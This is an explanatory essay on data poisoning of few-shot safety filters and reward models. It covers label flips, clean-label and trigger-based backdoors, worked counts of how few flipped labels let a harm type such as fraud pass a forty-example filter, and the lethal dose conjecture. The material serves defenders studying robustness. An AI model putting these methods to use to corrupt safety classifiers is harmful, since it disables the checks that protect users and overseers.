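# Data poisoning of safety filters trained on a few dozen examples

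## Safety filters built from a few dozen examples, and how they can be poisoned

A safety filter is a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe under a given policy. Online platforms run these filters on posts and comments, and companies that offer chatbots run them on what users type and what the model answers. Most filters learn their policy from labelled examples, which leaves them open to data poisoning, where someone changes or adds training examples to make the trained filter err in a way they choose. With large pretrained language models, developers can now build a "few-shot" filter from a few dozen examples or fewer. One bad example among fifty is 2% of the training set, so an attacker might need to corrupt very few.

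### What a filter does, and why examples run short

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes how chatbots are usually filtered. One filter, often called a guardrail, screens the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. Another may screen the answer, since an innocent-looking prompt can still produce a harmful answer.

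Such a filter can make a false negative, passing an unsafe text as safe, or a false positive, flagging a safe text as unsafe. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, tested several filters on BeaverTails, a public set of chatbot exchanges with human safety labels. Their own largest filter missed 12% of the unsafe exchanges and flagged 15% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter filter from Meta, missed 48% and flagged only 3%. Some of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "unsafe" rather than differences in accuracy, because the BeaverTails labellers set a low bar for calling something unsafe. Researchers often combine both kinds of error into one number, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall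 (the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags).

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional approach, in which developers curate thousands of examples under a fixed policy and train a classifier on them. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so it learns the rule from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. This matters for poisoning because anyone who controls the labels controls the policy that the filter enforces, regardless of the written policy.

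Thousands of examples take a long time to collect, and the policy may change before the work is done. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* that forums have different rules and change them often, for instance when a new subject such as COVID-19 arrives. When a news event, a new slur or a new pattern of attack creates a new harm, a safety team may have only a handful of known cases. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) stress in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that the team does not get to choose these cases.

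### Four ways to build one

The simplest method involves no training. The developer writes a few labelled examples, called in-context examples, into the model's prompt, followed by the text to classify, and the model continues the pattern. There are typically between two and twenty examples. The developer changes the policy by editing the prompt. However, the prompt has limited room, and results vary a good deal with the examples chosen, as Mozes and colleagues observed in their tests.

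The next two methods are forms of parameter-efficient tuning, in which the developer trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the large model's own weights fixed. A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a vector. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the input, and these need not correspond to any word. Training adjusts them gradually so that the model labels as many of the training examples correctly as possible. One copy of the model can then be used for many policies, each with its own soft prompt.

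LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, works inside the model instead. A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns becomes

W + (α/r) · AB

where A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed scaling constant. Only A and B change in training. Because r, the rank, is small, so is the number of trained values: r(m + n) instead of mn. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank of 32 that Elesedy and colleagues used, that is 262,144 values in place of 16.8 million. They set B to zero at the start, so training begins from the unmodified model. Their filter was not a few-shot one, however. It learned from 24,672 examples.

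The last method leaves the large model unchanged and trains a simple classifier, often called a probe, on its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. In its most basic form, a probe multiplies each activation by a trained weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a tool for finding out what information a model's internal states contain, and developers later turned them into safety monitors. Their main advantage is that they need little extra computation, since the monitored model has already done nearly all of it.

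In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained a probe, a linear classifier with 897 parameters, on the output of a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open model. With five examples, the probe outperformed Llama Guard 3 on their content-safety test, and with 15 it outperformed GPT-4o, then a leading general model, with an F1 of 0.87. But the unsafe texts came from one public collection and the safe texts from another, so a classifier could score well partly by telling the collections apart. The same kind of probe needed 55 examples to outperform GPT-4o at detecting prompt injections (attempts to override a developer's instructions to a model), where both classes came from a single dataset.

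The more recent *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives good reason to distrust such results on easy data. It found that on many public safety datasets a probe comes close to its best performance with 32 labels, often because single words reveal the label. Wu and Wei therefore built harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label, and trained probes on 20 models with 32 to a million labels. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, a probe on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 needed about 240 labels to cover half the distance between chance and its lowest achievable error. On the half-billion-parameter version, it needed 8,200. By the formula behind these figures, 32 labels would cover about 12% of the distance on the large model and less than half a percent on the small one. These probes read every layer; a simpler probe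 that read a single token got near its own lowest error with fewer labels. Still, a few dozen examples make a good filter only when the large model already separates the two classes clearly, and the developer may not know beforehand whether it does.

Balashankar and colleagues compared the first three methods on the same model, PaLM 62B, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters. It had already been tuned on four rules about toxic comments, and they gave it five examples of a fifth. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Five examples alone evidently help only a little with any of the three methods. Averaged over five choices of the new rule, the AUC was 0.73 before the model saw any examples of it, 0.75 with in-context examples, 0.77 with a soft prompt and 0.79 with LoRA.

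### Eighty examples against 24,000

Few-shot filters began to look practical three years ago, when Mozes and colleagues trained soft prompts for PaLM 62B on sets of 10 to 2,000 examples, half of them offensive. Each soft prompt had ten vectors of 8,192 trained numbers, or 81,920 in all. They compared the results with published scores for BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, with all its weights tuned on 24,000 examples. The test data were three sets of dialogue from ParlAI, a research platform. In the "standard" set, crowdworkers wrote offensive sentences. In the "adversarial" set, they wrote offensive sentences that an existing classifier mislabeled as safe. In the "multi-turn" set, the offensive language came at the end of a conversation.

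| F1 on offensive texts | Standard | Adversarial | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 24,000 examples | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| PaLM 62B, best result with up to 12 in-context examples | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| PaLM 62B, soft prompt, 80 examples | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| PaLM 62B, soft prompt, 2,000 examples | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| T5 XXL, soft prompt, 80 examples | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The filter trained on 80 examples roughly matched the one trained on 24,000 on the easy set and beat it on the two harder ones. On a separate collection of news-site comments with seven labels, such as "hostile" and "sarcastic", the 80-example filter matched or beat BERT on four labels and fell behind on three. Performance depended heavily on the size of the underlying model. T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, was useless with 80 examples but reached 0.90 and 0.91 on the first two sets with 2,000.

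The 80-example result also relied on 500 further labelled examples, which the researchers used to measure the soft prompt's loss after each pass through the training data and keep the best version. A forum moderator with only 80 labels might do somewhat worse. But the conclusion that one person could write a usable training set has held up. Mozes and colleagues suggested that a set this small may also be simpler to review and correct, which matters for security.

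### New policies since then

A developer who cannot collect even 80 examples of a new rule can add similar examples from the data for older rules. Balashankar and colleagues started with five examples of a new rule, searched the older data for the 100 most similar examples, and tuned a soft prompt on all 105. The average AUC on toxic comments rose from 0.77 to about 0.90. On a harder task, sorting everyday actions into five grades of moral approval, average F1 rose from 23% to 37%. Adding 100 random examples to that second task did not help, so the gain came from choosing similar ones. The original five examples have more influence than their number suggests, because they also determine which older examples are added. Rapid Response, a method for blocking newly discovered jailbreaks, instead expands a few known cases by having a language model write variants of them.

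Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to do without examples. The developer writes the policy in ordinary language and gives it to the model with each text to be checked. OpenAI released two open models of this kind in October 2025 and ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in March 2026 (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reported that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a text breaks a supplied policy could match or outperform much larger filters with fixed categories.

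It is less clear how well such filters handle policies unlike those they were trained on. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested widely used filters on the familiar categories of harm and then on rules for financial services. Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.65, while a general-purpose Llama model of the same size, with no special safety training, scored 0.81 on the financial rules. To keep models from memorising one rulebook, the researchers altered the policies during training by deleting categories or rewriting guidelines, and changed the labels to match. This raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the financial rules from 0.54 to 0.83, but a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did not improve (0.81 before, 0.80 after).

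Labelled examples are still used, for two reasons. First, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run on everything. Second, written policies often contain labelled examples. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests ends with six labelled requests, three marked as violations and three as safe, so a filter using it relies partly on six in-context examples.

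Commercial services accept sets of about the same size. According to its documentation as of mid-2026, Microsoft's *Custom categories*, part of the Azure cloud service, requires at least 50 examples of the content to flag and allows up to 5,000, or 10,000 in total with optional safe examples. A language model then expands the set before training. A faster version for emergencies, described in Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*, starts detecting similar content from "a few examples". Amazon requires even less. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a customer defines a forbidden topic in at most 200 characters and may add up to five sample phrases.

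### Kinds of poison and how to measure them

Suppose a bank trains a filter to flag requests for help with market manipulation. An attacker who wants such requests to get through can corrupt the training set in more than one way.

In a label flip, the attacker takes a genuine text and reverses its label, such as by marking a real request for help with manipulation as safe. Anyone who reads the text alongside its label may notice the error. In clean-label poisoning, the label is correct, and the attacker instead chooses or words the text to mislead the filter. For example, the attacker might add harmless texts, correctly marked safe, that share some feature with the unsafe texts they want the filter to pass later. A reviewer who only checks whether the labels are correct will find nothing wrong, even in a small set.

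A backdoor is a planted fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger, which can be a word, a phrase, a style or a subject. The term describes the effect on the trained filter, and an attacker can produce that effect with either flipped or clean labels. Poison without a trigger tends to raise the error rate on ordinary texts, so a decent test set may reveal it. A backdoored filter can keep its usual F1 score because ordinary test texts do not contain the trigger.

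For that reason researchers separately report the attack success rate, which is the share of unsafe inputs containing the trigger that the filter passes as safe. This rate needs to be compared with a baseline. The filter of Elesedy and colleagues missed 12% of unsafe exchanges with no attacker involved, so an attack success rate of 15% against it would indicate almost no effect, while 90% would indicate a severe one. The fairest baseline is a clean filter's result on the same inputs with the trigger in place, since odd additions to a text can confuse even an unpoisoned filter.

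There are also two ways to measure the size of an attack. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison share is that number divided by the size of the training set. Flipping one label among the 80 examples used by Mozes and colleagues gives a poison share of 1.25%. An attacker would have to flip 300 labels in BERT's training set to reach the same share.

### Who could corrupt the examples

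The most obvious potential attacker is a labeller. Labellers usually choose the label but not the text, so they would most naturally poison the data by flipping labels. Honest people often disagree about what breaks a policy, so a flipped label can pass as a judgement call.

An employee with access to the training set, or an intruder using that employee's account, can add, rewrite or delete examples and alter the test data that would otherwise expose the damage. The attack takes only a single edit when the whole training set is five phrases in a settings page.

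Malicious users can poison a filter without direct access to its training data. Balashankar and colleagues note that few-shot examples for safety often come from real user interactions or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. A platform that turns user reports into training examples lets strangers write part of its training set. A malicious user can choose the labels too if reports go in unchecked, but is limited to clean-label poison if a moderator checks each report and labels it correctly.

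Someone who publishes shared material could also poison a filter. Developers routinely build on public collections. Wu and Wei, for example, drew harmful requests from 31 public red-team datasets. There is no sign that anyone had tampered with those, but a developer who downloads a dataset trusts both its texts and its labels. Someone who publishes a finished adapter, such as a LoRA correction or a soft prompt, has an even greater advantage, because the developer receives only a file of numbers and has no training examples to review.

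## Flipped labels in a filter of forty examples

The damage from a few flipped labels depends on how the filter uses its examples to classify posts. Forty examples are few enough to work this out by hand. Suppose a forum moderator has labelled 20 safe posts and 20 unsafe ones. The unsafe posts cover five types of harm, including fraud, with four examples of each. An attacker who can edit the labels but not the posts wants the filter to let fraud through.

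### Three flips against a vote of neighbours

Suppose first that the filter uses a three-nearest-neighbours vote. A language model turns each post into a vector, and the filter gives a new post the majority label of the three training examples whose vectors are closest to the new post's. For simplicity, assume that the three nearest neighbours of a new fraud post are always among the four fraud examples.

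Each vote then leaves out exactly one fraud example. If the attacker flips one fraud label from unsafe to safe, at least two of the three neighbours still have the right label, and the filter still flags every fraud post. With two labels flipped, a fraud post passes only when the vote leaves out a correctly labelled example. This happens about half the time if each example is equally likely to be left out. With three labels flipped, or 7.5% of the training set, every possible vote contains at least two "safe" labels, and all fraud passes.

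The filter's decisions on other posts don't change, because posts of the other harm types have no fraud examples among their neighbours, and changing an unsafe label to safe can never make this filter flag a safe post. If fraud makes up 5% of the test set, accuracy falls by at most 5 points. In a test set of 100 posts, that is at most five extra errors, which the moderator could easily put down to chance.

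Careless labelling would rarely have this effect. There are 9,880 ways to pick three labels out of forty, and only 20 of them put all three in the same harm type. A labeller who reverses three labels at random therefore has about a 0.2% chance of making the filter let a whole harm type through. The chance of reversing exactly two labels of one type, which would let about half of that type through, is about 11%.

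The total size of the training set hardly matters here. If the moderator added 360 safe posts on unrelated subjects, the neighbours of a fraud post would still be the same fraud examples. Three flips would still be enough, though they would be only 0.75% of the set. If the moderator instead collected 40 fraud examples, the attacker would need about 20 flips to get half of the fraud through. The filter's resistance to flipped labels for a type of harm depends on how many examples cover that harm. The lethal dose conjecture extends this idea to a general limit on how much poison is tolerable.

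Real harm types overlap, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If one of a fraud post's three neighbours is a correctly labelled threat, the attack is harder. If one is a genuinely safe post, such as an honest advertisement, the attacker needs to flip only one of the other two labels for the filter to pass the fraud.

### The same flips against class averages

Now suppose the filter gives each post a single score and puts its threshold midway between the average score of the safe examples and that of the unsafe ones. Say the safe examples all score about 0 and the unsafe ones about 10, so the threshold is 5. After the same three flips, the "safe" class has 23 members, three of which score 10:

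safe average = (20 × 0 + 3 × 10) / 23 ≈ 1.30

threshold = (1.30 + 10) / 2 ≈ 5.65

A typical fraud post still scores about 10, and the filter still flags it. Only posts that score between 5 and 5.65 are classified differently. Even if the attacker flipped 19 of the 20 unsafe labels, the threshold would stay below 7.5.

This filter resists flipped labels because each example has only a small influence on any verdict, however similar it is to the new post. The same property makes the filter crude, since one threshold must serve all five types of harm. The filter is also much weaker against an attacker who can add texts. A single added example with the label "safe" and a score of 200 would push the threshold to about 9.8. This illustration takes the scores as given, whereas in most trained filters the flipped labels would also change how the filter computes them.

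It isn't clear which of the two a real few-shot filter resembles. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that large neural networks can memorise odd examples with little loss of performance on ordinary ones. Such networks seem closer to the vote of neighbours. A probe with a few hundred weights has less room for exceptions, but experiments are needed to show how much less.

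### Chosen flips against random ones

Much of the early evidence comes from support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place the boundary between two classes with the widest possible gap on either side. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, begins its history of label flipping with *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), which tested both random and deliberately chosen flips and proposed a correction to make SVMs more robust.

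Of these studies, *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) is the closest in size to a tiny filter. The researchers looked for the flips that would do the most damage after retraining. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, too many to check, so their method alternates between retraining the classifier and reselecting the flips. It favours flipped labels that disagree with the original classifier but agree with the retrained one, and it usually converges within ten rounds.

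In their first experiment, they trained SVMs on 100 artificial points with 20 labels flipped. Random flips hardly changed the error rate. For SVMs with a curved boundary, deliberately chosen flips raised the error rate from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern of points and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Biggio and colleagues' correction helped against random flips but not much against chosen ones.

They then took ten real datasets and measured what share of the labels had to change before the classifier did no better than guessing. Averaging their results over the ten datasets gives:

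| Labels flipped to reach 50% error | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary, 100 examples | 40% | 30% |
| Straight boundary, 300 examples | 42% | 26% |
| Curved boundary, 100 examples | 18% | 8% |
| Curved boundary, 300 examples | 32% | 13% |

The two boundaries differ in much the same way as neighbours and averages. The curved boundary gives most weight to nearby examples, so an attacker can bend it in one place with a few labels. It also gained more from extra data, with the attacker needing on average about 8 flips with 100 examples and about 38 with 300. For curved boundaries with 100 examples, the share of labels an attacker had to flip when choosing them ranged from 1.4% to 23.7% across datasets. The lowest figure is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because flipping only 2.5% of labels at random produced 50% error on that dataset, which suggests that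 the clean classifier was already close to guessing.

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022), a later study of four such attacks, supports the same conclusion. With 200 artificial examples and a curved boundary, flipping 20 chosen labels raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. On real datasets of 500 examples with a fifth of the labels flipped, chosen flips brought the error close to 50% in most cases, while with random flips it hardly reached 30%.

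Both studies gave the attacker complete knowledge of the training set. That assumption is generous for a large dataset but fair for forty examples, which a labeller can read in a few minutes. The bigger difference is that these attacks are indiscriminate. They try to raise the overall error rate, so an ordinary test set would probably expose them.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, distinguish indiscriminate attacks from targeted attacks, which aim at one known input, and from subpopulation attacks, which aim at a defined group of inputs. The fraud attack is a subpopulation attack. They tested indiscriminate attacks that add examples, and found that the effect depended greatly on the data. With 3% poison, the error of a straight-boundary SVM rose by less than 4 points on two pairs of handwritten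 digits, by about 9 on pictures of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on Enron, a collection of emails used to train spam filters. They proved that a linear classifier can resist poison when the classes lie far apart with little spread and the attacker has little freedom in choosing the added examples. The class averages of 0 and 10 in the example above fit that description. If real fraud posts scored between 5 and 6 instead, even the small shift in the threshold would let some of them through.

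### Flipping labels about safety

The best evidence for a language model and a narrower target comes from *SAFER*, in which Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked reward models. These models score a chatbot's answers, and the scores guide the chatbot's training. A reward model learns from preference pairs, each containing a prompt, the answer that labellers preferred and the one they rejected. Flipping a label means swapping the two answers.

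Shi and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 such pairs, most of them about safety. They wanted to damage the models' judgement of safety without affecting their judgement of ordinary chat. To choose which pairs to flip, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret. They kept 32 features, out of 16,384, that clearly related to safety. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly these features separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, and flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs.

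The table gives the results for the smaller model, which scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat when trained on clean data. The middle row shows an older method that selects pairs by the gap between their two answers' scores.

| | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 1% | Safety, 2.5% | Safety, 5% | Chat, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by score gap | 89.9 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
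| Chosen by safety features | 83.1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping half a percent of the labels, about 510 pairs chosen by safety features, lowered the model's safety score by nine points. Flipping the same number at random had no effect. At 5%, the flips chosen by safety features lowered the safety score by about 20 points while the chat score rose slightly, so a developer who tested only general quality would have no reason to worry. The larger model followed the same pattern, and its safety score fell from 94.9 to 75.1.

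The ranking can also help a defender. When the researchers removed the bottom 4% of pairs, where the preferred answer looked least safe compared with the rejected one, the smaller model's safety score rose to 94.2, slightly above the 93.0 from removing 4% at random.

This setting is closer to a safety filter than the SVMs are, because the model reads real text and judges whether it is safe. But the numbers don't carry over to a forty-example filter, since the smallest attack flipped more than ten times as many labels as the filter contains. Choosing pairs this way also required a trained reward model and its activations, whereas an attacker can read all forty examples and choose which labels to flip.

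### Backdoors made with labels alone

A trigger can be a topic, so the three flipped labels on fraud examples already form a simple backdoor. Planting a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere in the training data is harder, but Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) did this with images in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* by changing only the labels.

The researchers first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, using images that contained the trigger, and recorded how its weights changed during training. They then searched for labels that would make a model trained on clean images change in nearly the same way. They applied only the most influential label changes and left the other labels as they were. A model later trained on the clean images with the altered labels reacts to the trigger, even though none of its training images contained it.

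They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Their main trigger was a faint wave pattern laid over pictures of trucks. The attack success rate was 12% with 150 flipped labels, 55% with 300, 87% with 500 and 99.4% with 1,000, or 2% of the set. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two points. Simpler ways of choosing the labels needed roughly ten times as many flips. The success rate also depended heavily on the trigger. A more conspicuous one reached 95% with 300 flips, but one that altered only three pixels reached 30% with 1,500.

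One of their tests resembles a few-shot filter. The victim tuned only the last layer of a large pretrained image model, much as a developer trains a probe on a fixed language model. The attacker had prepared the labels for a small network of a different kind. This mismatch weakened the attack a good deal but didn't stop it, and with 1,500 flipped labels the success rate was about 40%.

The attack probably would not work on a filter trained on forty examples. It depends on finding many images whose labels together imitate the effect of the trigger, and forty texts offer few combinations. Flipping two percent of the labels would also mean flipping less than one label. For larger sets, such as the thousands of examples used to train a traditional filter, the result undermines the common assumption that a developer who controls the texts and hires outsiders only to label them is safe from backdoors.

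### The fewest labels that reverse one verdict

Other methods start from a single verdict and look for the smallest number of training labels that would have to change to reverse it. This is the question about fraud, applied to one post at a time.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, approximated the smallest set of training labels that must change to flip a prediction made by logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They estimated how far relabelling each training text would shift the probability for a given text, ranked the training texts by that estimate, and added up the shifts from the top until they were enough to move the probability across the threshold. Then they retrained the classifier with the new labels to check whether the prediction flipped.

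One of the datasets contained 9,632 training texts from a white supremacist forum, about a tenth of them hateful. Reversing the verdict on a test text took 49 relabellings on average, or about 0.5% of the training set. The method found a candidate set of examples to relabel for 99% of the test texts, and retraining with the new labels reversed the verdict for about 87%. Reversing a verdict by deleting examples took 412 deletions on average, using the deletion method from Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*.

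According to the relabelling study's abstract, changing fewer than 2% of labels can "always" reverse a prediction. That claim is too strong, because movie reviews required 2% on average, and in 39% of loan application cases the method found no set of labels that would reverse the prediction. The hate speech classifiers were poor, with F1 scores of 0.40 and 0.63 depending on the features, so many of their predictions were probably already close to the decision threshold.

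Some verdicts depended on a single label. After the researchers deliberately reversed 1,000 labels, the classifier called a harmless sentence about paying wages hateful. Correcting the label of one training text, which consisted of the word "Worker", fixed the error. Reversing up to 30% of the labels at random reduced accuracy only a little, but it clearly reduced the number of further changes needed to reverse a verdict. A filter can thus become much easier to attack before its test results get worse. The classifier's confidence didn't reliably indicate how hard a verdict was to overturn, since a few changes could reverse some of its most confident verdicts.

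*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker who knows only the family of classifier the victim will use. In one of its examples, relabelling two images of handwritten digits as 4s was enough to make a classifier classify a third image as a 4.

Researchers have since asked the same question about chatbot training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) looks for the fewest preference labels an attacker must flip to bring a trained model within a set distance of the behaviour they want, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the cost. Changing a model's overall behaviour is harder than changing one verdict. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which tests defences, a fixed number of flips sometimes could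 not achieve the attacker's full goal, so the researchers had to settle for part of it.

For some classifiers, the minimum number of label flips needed to change a verdict can be computed exactly. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives a method for SVMs with a setting under which every training example has the same weight. The verdict on a new text is the sign of a sum with one term per example, and the size of each term depends on how similar that example is to the new text. S is the total when terms that support the current verdict count as positive and terms that oppose it count as negative. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so it lowers the total by twice that term. The verdict changes once the flipped terms add up to more than S/2, and flipping the largest terms first takes the fewest flips.

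Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four fraud examples in the forty-example filter contributes 3 to the total for a new fraud post, each of the other 16 unsafe examples 0.3, and each of the 20 safe examples −0.2. The total is 12.8. Flipping one fraud label reduces it to 6.8, a second to 0.8 and a third to −5.2, so three flips let the post through, as they did in the vote of neighbours. If each of the 20 unsafe examples contributed 0.8 instead, the total would be almost the same, at 12, but the attacker would need eight flips.

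Exact answers are harder to get for neural networks. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) obtained the first ones by approximating mathematically how very wide networks train. It dealt with networks that classify linked items, such as the nodes of a graph, which differ considerably from a language model tuned on forty posts. The count is quick to compute, though, when a filter is a simple classifier on top of a fixed model. The approximate method of Yang, Xu and Yu took less than a third of a second per text with more than 9,000 examples, so a moderator with forty could run it on every post in the test set and see which verdicts depend on only one or two labels.

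## The lethal dose conjecture on how much poison can be tolerated

In the forty-example filter, three flipped labels defeated the vote of neighbours, while the class averages withstood nineteen. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) asked how much poison the best possible training method could withstand. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient method needs n clean examples to judge an input correctly, then no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than the order of N/n poisoned ones.

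Intuitively, if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random selection of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. Any selection large enough to learn from is therefore likely to include some poison.

### What the conjecture claims

The claim concerns one input at a time. For a given post, n is the smallest number of randomly drawn clean examples that some method needs to give the correct label with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The "correct" label is the most likely one, since honest labellers can disagree. Wang and colleagues chose this form because inputs differ in difficulty. An average over all inputs would hide the ones that are easy to attack. Among handwritten digits, for example, a 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8, so the researchers expected the 8 to be easier to attack.

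The attacker knows how clean data are distributed and can both insert and remove examples. A label flip counts as one removal and one insertion. According to the conjecture, every method has an attack that makes on average no more than a constant times N/n changes and reduces the chance of a correct verdict to that of a random guess, which is 50% with two labels. "Tolerating" poison is therefore a low standard. A filter that lets a particular fraud post through 40% of the time has still tolerated the attack, because it is right more often than a random guess.

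The conjecture has to exclude some methods. A filter that calls everything unsafe needs no examples to judge a fraud post correctly, and nobody can poison it. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only "plausible" methods, which they define separately for each task. In two of their three proved cases, swapping the labels in the training set must swap a plausible method's predictions. A large pretrained model may not meet that condition, because it has usually learned a lot about fraud before it sees any examples. The proofs therefore don't directly cover the filters that developers build from a few dozen examples.

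### Why similar distributions limit every method

The general argument for the conjecture compares two policies that are identical except that fraud is unsafe under the first and allowed under the second. A filter has to learn from its examples which policy applies.

Each policy gives a probability distribution over labelled examples. The total variation distance between two distributions U and V is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event A:

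δ(U, V) = max |U(A) − V(A)|

If 5% of posts are fraud, δ is 0.05. The event "a fraud post labelled unsafe" has a probability of 5% under the first policy and zero under the second, and no event's probability differs more between the two policies.

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about this distance. The first is that, for any yes-or-no test applied to n examples, the probability of a "yes" differs between the two distributions by at most n × δ. This is because examples can be drawn from the two distributions in pairs whose members differ with probability δ, the lowest possible. The chance that any of n pairs differs is then at most nδ, and if none differs, the test must give the same answer for both distributions. With δ = 0.05, the filter needs at least 0.5/0.05 = 10 examples for the chance of a "yes" to differ by 50 percentage points between the two policies.

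The second theorem uses the pairing to construct an attack, in which the attacker replaces each of the N training examples with its partner from the other distribution. This changes δN examples on average, and the result has exactly the distribution that the second policy would have produced. With 80 examples, the attacker relabels four fraud posts on average. No method can detect the change from the examples alone, so a filter that would correctly learn to allow fraud under the second policy will also allow it under the first.

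A smaller distance thus makes the task harder to learn and lets an attack succeed with fewer changes. If n is about 1/δ, the attack needs about N/n changes. But the theorems don't establish this in general, because the first one gives only a minimum for n, and the true number can be much larger when labels are noisy.

### A case that can be worked out exactly

In instance memorization, one of the proved cases, there are m equally common inputs, and the label of one reveals nothing about the label of another. For example, suppose a forum has arbitrarily banned some of 20 slang terms. The filter can learn whether a term is banned only if that term appears in its examples.

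The probability that n random examples all miss a particular term is (19/20)ⁿ, and in that case the filter can only guess. Its chance of being right is therefore at most

1 − ½ × (19/20)ⁿ

The chance of a correct verdict reaches 90% at n = 32. The attacker can delete every example containing the term, which takes four deletions on average in a set of 80. Since N/n is 80/32 = 2.5, the attack takes 1.6 times N/n deletions. If a 75% chance of being right were enough, n would be 14 and N/n would be 5.7, but the attack would still take four deletions. The constant relating the number of deletions to N/n therefore depends partly on how accurate the verdict must be.

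The attack leaves no false labels for a reviewer to find. As with the vote of neighbours, the amount of poisoning it needs depends on how many examples cover the input. The conjecture also fits the earlier observation that adding 360 safe posts on unrelated subjects to that filter's training set would not help. N becomes ten times larger, but a random example is now a tenth as likely to concern fraud. The filter therefore needs about ten times as many random examples to learn about fraud, so N/n stays about the same.

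### What it means for eighty examples

For a training set the size of the one that Mozes and colleagues used, the conjecture gives these figures:

| Clean examples needed (n) | N/n for N = 80 | Poison share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 20% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 80 | 1 | 1.25% |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because nobody knows the constants for real filters. If the true constant were a third or three, the 4 in the middle row would become about 1 or 12. Whatever n is, no method can tolerate more than about 40 changed labels, because an attacker who reassigns all 80 labels by coin flips changes 40 of them on average and leaves nothing to learn.

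The last row is probably the most relevant to few-shot filters. A developer who stops labelling as soon as the filter works has an N close to n, and can then tolerate about one bad example. One labelling mistake might use up that tolerance even without an attacker. Under the conjecture, collecting twice as many examples as the filter needs would roughly double the tolerance, provided that the new examples cover the same range of inputs.

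The other way to raise the tolerance is to lower n. Mozes and colleagues got a useful filter from 80 examples with PaLM 62B, whereas T5 XXL was useless with 80 and good with 2,000. If PaLM needs at most 80 examples for a typical post, then N/n for a set of 2,000 is at least 25. If T5 needs between 80 and 2,000, N/n is between 1 and 25. A written policy could also lower n, since the examples would only have to cover what the policy leaves unclear.

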